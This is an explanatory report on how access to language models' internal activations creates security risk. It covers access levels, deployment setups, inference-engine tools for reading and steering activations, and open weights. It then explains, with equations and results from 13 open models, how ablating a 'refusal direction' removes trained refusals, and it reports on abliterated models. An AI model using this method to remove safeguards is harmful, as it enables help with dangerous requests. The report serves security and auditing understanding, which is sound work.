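# Access to a model's internal activations as a security risk in deployed language models

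## Activations, refusals and levels of access

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. To produce each token, the network passes the text through many layers of arithmetic. The vectors of numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They differ from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that stay the same from one request to the next. Activations depend on the text being processed and exist only while the model runs, unless software stores them.

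Ordinary chatbot users only send and receive text, but the computer running the model also holds its activations. Someone who can read them may learn things about a conversation or the model that the reply does not show, and someone who can alter them can change the model's behaviour without finding a clever prompt. The training that makes models decline dangerous requests works through these same activations, so it offers no separate protection against someone who can reach them.

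### One request through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (or weights) is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for it. The model is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but larger models compute in broadly the same way.

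Suppose a user asks for the name of a river in Egypt. Software splits the request into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. This number is the index of a row in a table. The row, called the token's embedding, is a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output.

Each layer adds to it twice. Attention computes a contribution from the vectors of the token itself and of the tokens before it, which is how the vector for "Egypt" comes to carry information about "river". A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately and adds a contribution of its own. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's update as

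$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and $x_{1:i}^{(l)}$ stands for the streams of all tokens up to and including that one. (The equations leave out positional embeddings, which encode word order, and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors.) After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into 128,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, the software picks a token, perhaps "Nile", appends it to the text, and the model runs again for the token after that.

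Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. This matters for security because a vector that somebody inserts partway through stays in the input to every later layer, unless one of those layers cancels it.

The state is also large. With one vector of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, and 2 bytes for each number, it comes to

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes} = 256 \text{ KB per token}$$

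and this count omits the half-way values $\tilde{x}$ and the 14,336 numbers inside each MLP. The same token as text takes about four bytes, since Llama 3's vocabulary averages 3.94 characters of English per token. A conversation of a thousand tokens, 4 KB of text, therefore passes through about 250 MB of residual stream. Much of that is probably redundant, so the ratio overstates what an eavesdropper would gain, but it gives an idea of how little of the computation reaches the user.

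### The KV cache

Most activations do not last. Once the next layer has used a vector, the software can reuse the memory. The main exception comes from attention. Each layer projects a token's vector into a query, a key and a value; the new token's query, compared with the keys of all tokens so far, yields a set of weights, and the layer takes a weighted sum of the values:

$$o_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V$$

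Here $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of every token up to $t$, and $d_h$ is the length of one key. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the old keys and values never change. The inference engine, the software that runs a model and serves requests, stores them in the KV cache to avoid computing them again.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the size of the key-value cache as $2 L n_{kv} d_h w$ bytes per token. Each of the $L$ layers has $n_{kv}$ key-value heads (parallel units of attention), and each head stores a key and a value of $d_h$ numbers, at $w$ bytes a number. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 such heads per layer and keys of length 128, stored at 2 bytes a number, which makes $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072$ bytes, or 128 KB per token, half the size of the residual stream. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation.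 For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Singh puts a single sequence of 128,000 tokens at 42 GB, more than half the memory of a common data-centre chip.

Engineers respond to figures of that size by sharing caches and moving them around. Singh's survey covers engines that keep the cached state of a common opening, such as a standard set of instructions, and reuse it across requests. It also covers systems that move caches from the chip to the server's main memory or to disk. Both techniques save money but leave activations in more places, or for longer, than the computation requires.

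*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) goes further and proposes keeping the cache of every past session as a personal assistant's long-term memory. At 30,000 tokens a day, it estimates that this would take 0.34 to 3.6 TB per user per year, against 49 MB for the same conversations as text. The paper offers a design and a cost model but no measured results yet. The design relies on the fact that restoring a cache and appending a question gives the same result as processing the whole text again, apart from rounding errors, if the weights, positions and other settings match. This is also true of existing caches, so a stored cache can stand in for the conversation, and anyone who alters the cache also changes the answers that draw on it.

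Recent designs differ from the worked example. *Minima-KV*, a 2026 paper on cache compression, describes the open model Qwen3.6-27B, which keeps a cache of this kind in only 16 of its 64 layers. This cache takes up 65,536 bytes per token. The other layers use a separate state whose size does not grow with the text.

### Refusals and filters

A chat model refuses harmful requests, such as for help with a weapon, because its developer trained it to. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers fine-tune the model, changing its weights further until it follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. The architecture has no separate part for refusal. The model computes it in the same residual stream as grammar or geography, and Arditi and colleagues traced it in each of 13 open chat models to a single "refusal direction" in that stream. Developers also keep "helpful-only" models,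 which lack the refusal training, for their own tests.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests do not always refuse them, and their refusal rates vary. A jailbreak prompt is input text written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on a set of jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks, the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. More refusal is not always the aim. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts it as progress that the model handles unsafe requests safely while refusing fewer harmless ones.

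Unlike trained refusals, input and output filters are separate from the main model. They are programs, often smaller models called classifiers, that check a request before the main model answers it or check the answer before the user gets it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, which is open to the general public, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. A thief who copied the weights would get the trained refusals but not the filters.

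The separation between a model and its filters has become less clear. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which check the model's internal numbers instead of its text for signs of cyber abuse. These classifiers are still outside the model, but someone with enough access could now change their input.

### Read access, write access and the three boxes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. For activations, extracting data requires read access, the ability to see the values, and causing an effect requires write access, the ability to change them during a run. A system can grant one without the other. A log of stored activations gives only read access, while an interface that accepts a vector and adds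 it to the residual stream gives write access even if it never shows the stream to anyone.

Read access also varies in degree. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) rank it from the output text to token probabilities, then to the last hidden layer, and back through the earlier layers to the first. They trained small detectors to recognise lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the only crucial step was from token probabilities to the last hidden layer. In another task, catching a developer who passes off a classifier's response to one input as its response to another, the early layers helped most. The level of access needed evidently depends on the task. These results concern auditors, but an attacker with the same access would have the same data.

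*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common vocabulary, which has three levels, to describe the access AI companies might grant to vetted outside evaluators. Leaving fine-tuning aside for now, these levels correspond to read and write access as follows.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Access to activations |
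|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and examine outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | None |
| Grey-box | Also see token probabilities, logits and some inner activations, and adjust how the software picks tokens | Read |
| White-box | Also view and change the model's internal states, and use gradients (which show how a small change in each number would affect the result) | Read and write |

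Charnock and colleagues list latent-space attacks, which work by altering activations, among the things grey-box access makes possible. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), from which they take the three levels of access, rules out such attacks for ordinary grey-box access. It does allow them at an in-between level called "de facto white-box", where a person can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. A person can therefore have write access to activations without possessing the weights.

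Researchers disagree about where fine-tuning belongs on the scale. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, do the same in their definitions, but their table lists fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserves white-box for users who can also set the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies fine-tuning as "outside-the-box", along with training data and documentation. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calls attacks through hosted fine-tuning services black-box because the customer uploads examples but has no direct access to the weights.

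These choices are all defensible, because the scale mostly ranks what a person can see, and fine-tuning can change a model thoroughly without showing the person anything. For example, a customer of a hosted service may alter the weights without reading any activations. It is clearer to classify both fine-tuning and changes to activations as tampering, meaning any change to a model's weights or activations rather than its input, and to ask separately what the tamperer can see.

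### Four attackers

The same words can also describe an organisation's position. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, describes the typical grey-box party as a company that deploys somebody else's model and has the logs and prompts but no model internals. By Charnock and colleagues' definition, that company might have only black-box access. The forensics paper also warns against inferring access from role, since one party may have different access in different incidents. With that caution, four attackers cover the cases that matter here.

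A customer uses the model through a website or a programming interface. By default, this access is black-box and limited by the model's trained refusals and the provider's filters. Some services also offer token probabilities or hosted fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues note that an analyst can infer architectural details, such as the width of the hidden layers, from token probabilities.

The operator of a server runs the inference engine, and may be the model's developer, a company hosting the model for others, or an employee of either with administrator rights. The operator controls the machine that holds the activations and can in principle read and change them, though the effort required depends on the software and any protection built into the hardware. The operator may also be able to decide whether the filters run.

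A third party, who is neither a customer nor the operator, might reach the serving system through, for example, an open network port, a flaw in the engine or hardware shared with another tenant. Their access depends on where they get in. Someone who intercepts traffic between two servers may only be able to read activations, whereas someone who takes control of the engine has the operator's powers.

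Someone who has a model's weights has the model itself as a file. If the developer publishes open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Otherwise, getting the weights takes a theft or a leak. The holder has full white-box access, can choose whether to run the provider's filters, and keeps the copy even if the developer later withdraws the model.

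## Which ways of deploying a model expose its activations

Activations exist on the machine that runs a model, so who can reach them mostly depends on who controls that machine. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, customers get only the access to activations that the interface offers, which is usually none. When the model runs on a user's hardware, the user can read and change what is in memory unless the device prevents it. A customer who uses a model with public weights through someone else's interface sees no more of its activations than a customer of a closed model.

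The table lists the access a user has in each of eight arrangements. In the last row, the user runs one of the machines. "Provider" means whoever supplies the model or the service.

| Deployment | Read access | Write access | Possession of the weights | Can the provider watch or revoke use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only API | None | None | No | Yes, both |
| API that returns token probabilities | Partial and indirect, last layer only | None | No | Yes, both |
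| Hosted fine-tuning | None | None directly, though training changes the weights and so all later activations | No | Yes, both |
| Hosted steering service | From none to full, depending on the service | Yes, within the service's limits | No | Yes, both |
| Open weights on a rented server | Full | Full | Yes | The developer can do neither; the server's owner can end the rental |
| Open weights on one's own machine | Full | Full | Yes | No |
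| Closed model shipped on a device | None by default; full for someone who defeats the device's protections | Same as for reading | Yes, though usually in a locked form | In part, through updates and accounts, but not once someone has extracted a copy |
| Inference split between machines | Activations that pass through the user's machine | The same activations | Usually a part | A coordinator can exclude a machine but cannot see what it does with the data |

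The last column matters because attacks take trial and error. An attacker who works through a provider's servers leaves a record there and may lose the account before finishing, while one who has the weights can fail as often as necessary without anyone noticing.

### APIs and hosted fine-tuning

Developers of closed models mostly sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive text back. The server computes activations for every request but does not return them. In a blog post on steering, Goedecke says this is why ordinary users cannot steer closed models by changing their activations. Users have neither the weights nor the activations, so only OpenAI could find or offer steering vectors for a model like GPT-5.5.

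Some APIs also return token probabilities, and these reveal a little more than they seem to. The model turns its final hidden vector $h$ into logits $z$ with a single matrix multiplication:

$$z = W h$$

In Llama 3 8B, the last hidden vector $h$ has 4,096 numbers and the logit vector $z$ has 128,000, so the logits hold only 4,096 numbers' worth of information. Someone who collected complete logits for several thousand varied prompts could use linear algebra to find the model's width, 4,096. They could also recover each hidden vector up to a fixed change of coordinates, which would give them 4,096 mixtures of the original numbers, mixed the same way for every prompt. A simple detector trained on these mixtures should work about as well as one trained on the originals. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained gained most from access to the last hidden layer, and complete logits come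 close to providing that access.

APIs that offer probabilities generally give them for only a few of the most likely tokens at each position. Reconstructing the final layer's activations from so few numbers takes far more requests, all of which the provider can see. Even then, the customer cannot read the earlier layers or change activations at any layer.

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider trains a copy of the model, or an add-on to it, on the customer's example conversations. This may change every activation, but the customer sees none of them. The provider keeps the new weights and the training examples, so it can inspect the examples, filter the model's answers or delete the model. Some hosts of open models also accept a LoRA, a small set of added matrices, that the customer made elsewhere. The host then has no training data to inspect, and the customer directly chooses the values in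 the matrices.

### Hosted steering services and research platforms

A few services do let customers change activations. The interpretability company Goodfire launched one called Ember in December 2024, with two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ember's customers worked with "features". To find them, Goodfire trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's residual stream. Such a network learns to rebuild each residual vector $x$ from a small selection out of a long list of fixed directions:

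$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is present at the current token, and $b$ is a constant. For any token, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Many of the directions correspond to something a person can name, and Goodfire's examples include "conciseness" and "technical explanation". A customer who turned up a feature in effect added a multiple of its direction to the stream, so Ember amounted to a catalogue of labelled steering vectors. Customers who did not know which features to use could describe the behaviour they wanted in a short prompt, and a function called Auto Steer would look for suitable features and strengths.

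Ember also gave customers some read access by showing them how active each feature was on their own text. Goodfire used three features to build a classifier of sentiment in financial news and reported 75% accuracy. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a Goodfire post from November 2024, describes ways the company expected customers to use write access, such as shortening a model's answers by varying amounts or having a customer-service agent offer bigger discounts when the model detected anger. Goodfire's demonstration, "Conscious Llama", used several features to make a model talk at length about consciousness, which the unmodified model does not do.

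Goodfire also promoted Ember as a defence. A program could detect a pattern of activity typical of jailbreak prompts and then turn up the model's refusal feature. The company tested this on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. The same kind of control could also turn refusal down, and Goodfire filtered the features it offered. By February 2026 it had deprecated the API, according to a notice above the November 2024 post. The notice gives no reason.

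Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, is still running and says its API dates from March 2024. Users can search more than 50 million features and vectors. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, a user picks a feature, sets its strength and gets two replies, one from the normal model and one from the steered model. Signed-in users can also upload their own vectors. The service allows 240 steering requests an hour. Software can call the same functions, and Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* lists functions that return steered text, activations and the raw vector behind a feature.

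A provider has less control when users can upload their own vectors. With a fixed list of features, the provider can read the labels and remove any features it does not want users to adjust. An uploaded vector is a list of several thousand numbers with no label, or with whatever label the user gave it. To find out what the vector does, the provider would have to compare it with known directions or look at the text the model produces when the vector is applied.

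The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for researchers on infrastructure hosted by the US National Science Foundation, gives much more access to activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes ordinary code that marks where in the model to read or replace a value. NNsight, a software package, records these operations as a graph and sends it to NDIF's server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns whatever the researcher asked to save. Many people can share one loaded copy of a model, each with their own changes.

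According to NDIF's *Get Started*, anyone who registers for a key can use the service for free, and the hosted models include various sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The largest model shown in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which few university groups could run themselves. The Bau Lab, which develops the system, describes it as a way to study and customise a large model "without taking custody of the weights". This is close to the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe.

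That separation is hard to maintain. NDIF lists model parameters, along with activations and gradients, among what NNsight can access. It doesn't matter if a researcher saves some of an open model's parameters, but anyone who offered a closed model this way would have to stop users from copying its parameters piece by piece.

Steer, a newer service, takes nearly the opposite approach. The user types in a concept, such as "17th-century Dutch painting", and chooses low, medium or strong. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* explains that the system compares the model's activations on about 70 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in topic, averages the differences into a steering vector, and applies the vector while the user chats. The user never handles a vector or sees an activation. Ramp Labs fixed the three strengths after finding that steering too hard made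 models repeat themselves or write nonsense. An early version built on a Qwen model switched to Mandarin when steered hard enough. This is still write access, and only the interface limits it, because the underlying system would accept any vector.

All of these services host open models. Anyone they refused could download the same weights, so the services mainly save an attacker from buying hardware and reduce how much they need to learn. A steering service for a closed model would be a more serious risk, because it would give outsiders an ability they could not otherwise have. Anthropic has tried this on a small scale, choosing both the features and the testers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*, the company offered interested developers a selection of Claude's internal features, with documentation and sample code, and asked them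 to share their projects and give feedback.

### What inference engines let an operator do

A company that serves a model to many customers runs it in an inference engine built for speed. These engines traditionally offered no convenient way to look at activations, so researchers who wanted them used slower software. Engines now make this easier, largely because engineers needed activations to make models faster.

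Their reason was speculative decoding. A large model normally has to run once for each new token, and most of each run is spent moving weights through memory. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. A good draft model therefore saves many runs. Its predictions improve if it also receives hidden states, which are the residual-stream vectors from some of the large model's layers. Schmitt-Ulms says in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that speculative decoding can run at up to two to five times the normal speed, depending on the method.

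A draft model of this kind has to be trained on a large collection of hidden states. Developers used to produce these with either heavily patched copies of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, or slower software whose numbers could differ slightly from the engine's. Since version 0.18.0, vLLM can save hidden states itself by combining two existing mechanisms.

vLLM can save hidden states to disk by combining two existing mechanisms. One passes hidden states from the large model to the draft model during speculative decoding. The other moves the KV cache from GPU memory to disk, shared memory or another machine. vLLM's engineers noticed that hidden states resemble cache entries, because each token has its own set, which is valid only together with the text before it. They therefore attached a dummy draft model that predicts no tokens. It receives hidden states as a real draft model would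 and stores them unchanged in its own cache. The cache-moving mechanism then writes that cache to disk.

The dummy model seems a roundabout solution, but sending the hidden states back with the reply was impractical. Schmitt-Ulms works through the case of a model with a width of 4,096, four saved layers and a text of 8,000 tokens (8,192 to be exact), at 2 bytes a number:

$$8{,}192 \times 4 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \approx 268 \text{ million bytes}$$

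The same text would fit in a file of about 32 KB. vLLM therefore saves the hidden states to a file on the server and puts only the file's location in the reply. A customer who learned that location would still need access to the server's storage to read the file.

vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* makes clear that the operator has to switch the function on when starting the server. Once it is on, an individual request can ask the engine to save the hidden states of the generated tokens as well as those of the prompt. A client can also choose where the file goes, but only if the operator has allowed it, and the documentation advises this only for trusted clients because they could then write to arbitrary places on the server. Its advice for live servers assumes that the client will delete the files promptly. Until somebody does, they are a record of the conversation in a form that few administrators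 will think of as a transcript.

This function gives read access only. vLLM Hook, a plug-in that IBM researchers started, adds write access. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides the plug-in's functions into passive programming, which copies internal states while the model answers as usual, and active programming, which changes those states and therefore the answer. The plug-in can read attention queries and keys as well as hidden states, and it can add a steering vector during generation. Version 1, from November 2026, works on stored batches of text and on a live server, and Ko and colleagues report only a small loss of speed.

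vLLM now has a built-in function for reading hidden states, so Ko and colleagues' statement that vLLM on its own supports neither reading nor changing internal states is out of date on reading. IBM's project page, *vLLM.hook*, compares the plug-in with this function and reports that the two give numerically equivalent results when they save every token. The plug-in avoids the extra graphics memory that the built-in function's dummy draft model takes up.

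Most of the plug-in's listed uses are protective or mundane. Ko and colleagues show it detecting prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model processes), estimating whether an answer is a hallucination, scoring the risk of an AI agent's next action, and ranking documents by relevance. They argue for write access because a provider may need to correct a model's behaviour without taking it offline for retraining. These are good reasons for an operator to install the plug-in, so more production servers than before will probably have software that can read and alter activations.

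Other groups have built similar tools for very large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified an inference server to collect 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, and to steer the model partway through its reasoning. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, presents the open-source engine behind Neuronpedia, which builds on vLLM and can read and write activations at 34 kinds of points inside a model at close to normal serving speed. Lin reports that the engine has more than 40 times the throughput of a standard research library on one large DeepSeek model. Operators no longer have to accept a slow service to work with activations.

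All these tools give access to the operator, and customers get it only if the operator passes it on, for example by returning the saved files or accepting steering instructions with a request. An operator might also do this by mistake. vLLM Hook lets individual requests override the steering vector and its strength, which suits a company whose own software writes all the requests. If the same server accepted requests from the public without removing those fields, anyone who could send a request could steer the model.

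### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them is the operator. They can do everything the engines above can do, and anything else they choose to program, because activations are intermediate results of arithmetic on the weights and the input. They can save or replace any of these results, compute gradients, fine-tune the model, or build a change to the activations permanently into the weights.

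The developer of an open model cannot withdraw access to its activations once others have downloaded the files. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working. By contrast, a company that discovers a weakness in a model behind an API can change the model for all its customers within hours. An open model's licence may forbid certain uses, and a court may enforce it against an identifiable company, but the licence does not stop the software from running.

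Renting a server changes this less than it might seem to. Large open models do not fit on ordinary computers, so most people who want to run one themselves will have to rent. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 송 (2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 TB, which would fill about 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. The owner of the rented machines knows who is paying, can end the contract, and may be technically able to inspect the memory unless the hardware encrypts it. But the renter can copy the files and move to another company, and the model's developer is not involved.

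Smaller models can run without rented hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best AI systems from a year or less earlier.

How much this exposure matters depends on how good open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For a given open model, he found the date on which a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

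The gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measurements give a wider gap, especially in cyber capabilities, which worry security researchers most. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber capabilities index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found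 a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate.

Whichever figure is right, abilities that exist only behind a closed API today will probably be available with full access to activations within a year. Some of these abilities are already useful to an attacker. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

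People remove the safeguards from open models and share the results. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for publishing models, held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Abliteration removes refusal by permanently changing a model's weights, and works on the same directions as activation steering. Someone who wants such a model therefore doesn't need to know how to make one. The count relies on tags chosen by uploaders, so it misses unlabelled models and includes models modified by other methods and some that may still refuse many requests. It also doesn't measure how many people use the models.

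Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. A model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for either, and the company has not explained how it decides which models break the rule. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. It left up another version from the same uploader, available to users who accepted certain conditions, and a modified Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told him that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone was different. Taking a model down makes it harder to find but doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

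Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An attacker doesn't need access to a model's activations for requests it already answers. Such access matters most for open models trained to refuse harmful requests, and for closed models if an attacker gains access to their weights or servers.

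### Closed models on users' devices

Phones and laptops increasingly come with small language models whose weights the manufacturer does not publish. An app normally uses such a model through the operating system, which accepts and returns text, so the app's developer has no more access than a customer of a text-only API. The device's owner may be able to get more access, because the weights are stored on the device.

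A manufacturer can encrypt the file that contains a model's weights. But the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the device must also hold the key and keep the decrypted weights somewhere in memory while the model runs. Anyone with full control of the operating system can look for them there, unless the hardware isolates that part of memory even from the operating system. Protection on a device therefore makes extraction harder, and how much harder depends on the chip and software.

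An attacker who has the device has some advantages over one who attacks a server, because they can work on it for as long as they like and repeated failures need not alert anyone. If one person extracts the model and shares the file, others can use it without repeating the attack. The model is then in much the same position as one with open weights, except that users may have to work out its format and structure without documentation. The manufacturer can replace the model in its next update or block an account, but neither step affects the extracted copy.

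The danger is currently limited because a model small enough for a phone is much weaker than the best open models, which anyone can download. An attacker who wants a capable assistant therefore has little reason to target the phone's model, though there is more reason to do so for someone who wants to study a particular manufacturer's safeguards or copy its work.

### Inference split between machines

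A model that is too large or too slow on one machine can run on several, and one way is to give each machine some of the layers. The first machine runs the tokens through its layers and sends the resulting residual-stream vectors to the second, which continues from there. In Llama 3 8B, the vector for each token takes up 8 KB, which is small enough to send over an ordinary network. Each machine's operator holds only part of the weights, but sees every vector that arrives and can change it before passing it on.

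In another arrangement, common in data centres, one group of machines processes the prompt and a second group generates the answer. The first group sends the KV cache to the second so that the second doesn't have to process the prompt again. vLLM's mechanism for moving the cache, which its engineers reused to save hidden states, also supports this arrangement.

Splitting a model across machines that one company owns involves no new party, but it sends activations over a network where somebody might intercept or alter them. When the machines belong to different people, as in projects that pool volunteers' computers, every participant can read and change some of the activations by design. Encrypting the connection protects against outsiders but not against participants, who must decrypt the activations to compute with them and may be able to reconstruct the user's prompt from them.

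## How changing activations removes refusals

Anyone with write access to a chat model's activations can usually stop the model from refusing requests by removing one component of those activations. This takes a few lines of algebra and no training. It works because harmful requests shift the activations in a fairly consistent way, and refusal depends on that shift. Researchers published the method in 2024. Later work has shown that refusal involves more than a single component, but removing one is still enough in most of the open models tested so far.

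### Difference of means, addition and ablation

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the residual stream at the same place in every run. Call the average vector for the harmful requests $\mu$ and the average for the harmless ones $\nu$. The difference of means is

$$r = \mu - \nu$$

Requests vary in topic and wording, but much of that variation cancels out in the averages, so $r$ mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. The direction of $r$ is the refusal direction, and the length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages. Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat{r}$, a vector of length 1 that points the same way.

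Arditi and colleagues calculated such a vector at many places in each model. They tested these vectors on separate requests and kept the one that performed best. Removing it had to reduce refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to stay much the same. Calculating the vectors requires examples of harmful requests, but not harmful answers to them.

They then used the vector to change activations in two ways. Activation addition adds it to the residual stream:

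$$x' = x + r$$

This moves the activations of a harmless request towards the place where those of harmful requests normally lie. Every vector moves by the same amount, whatever it was before. Directional ablation instead removes whatever amount of the refusal direction a vector already contains:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

The dot product $\hat{r} \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $\hat{r}$. A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Take $x = (5, 2)$ and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. Then

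$$\hat{r} \cdot x = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4.6$$

$$x' = (5, 2) - 4.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.24, -1.68)$$

and nothing is left along $\hat{r}$, since $0.6 \times 2.24 - 0.8 \times 1.68 = 0$.

With only two dimensions, the ablation removes about half of the vector's length. In Llama 3 8B, it would leave 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions untouched, which helps explain why an ablated model still writes sensibly. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, a later layer could restore the removed component. Arditi and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation after each addition, for every token.

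### Results on thirteen open models

The 13 chat models in the 2024 study came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm, such as malware, fraud and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers ablated the refusal direction, the models refused far less often and produced answers that a separate safety classifier marked as unsafe.

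For the reverse test, the researchers added the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused these too. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation shows that these models need the direction to refuse, and addition shows that the direction is enough to make them refuse even harmless requests.

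An attacker with write access can remove the refusal direction directly, and some jailbreak prompts suppress it through the input. Arditi and colleagues found that a nonsense suffix that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B strongly suppressed the direction, while a random suffix of the same length did not. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured the same direction under six kinds of jailbreak prompt, and all six reduced it, by up to 83%.

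Ablation had little effect on general ability. After a permanent version of the edit, Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a test of school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, and Arditi and colleagues suggest that the edit lowers scores because these topics are close to what models refuse.

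They call the vector a "refusal direction" because of what it does, but say that it might represent something like harm or danger. *HARC* (2026) finds separate directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for recognising that a request is harmful and for refusing it. The two directions differ most in the late layers of the Llama model. A model may therefore still recognise a request as harmful after its refusal has been suppressed, and *HARC* proposes that some jailbreak prompts work this way.

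### Storing the edit in the weights

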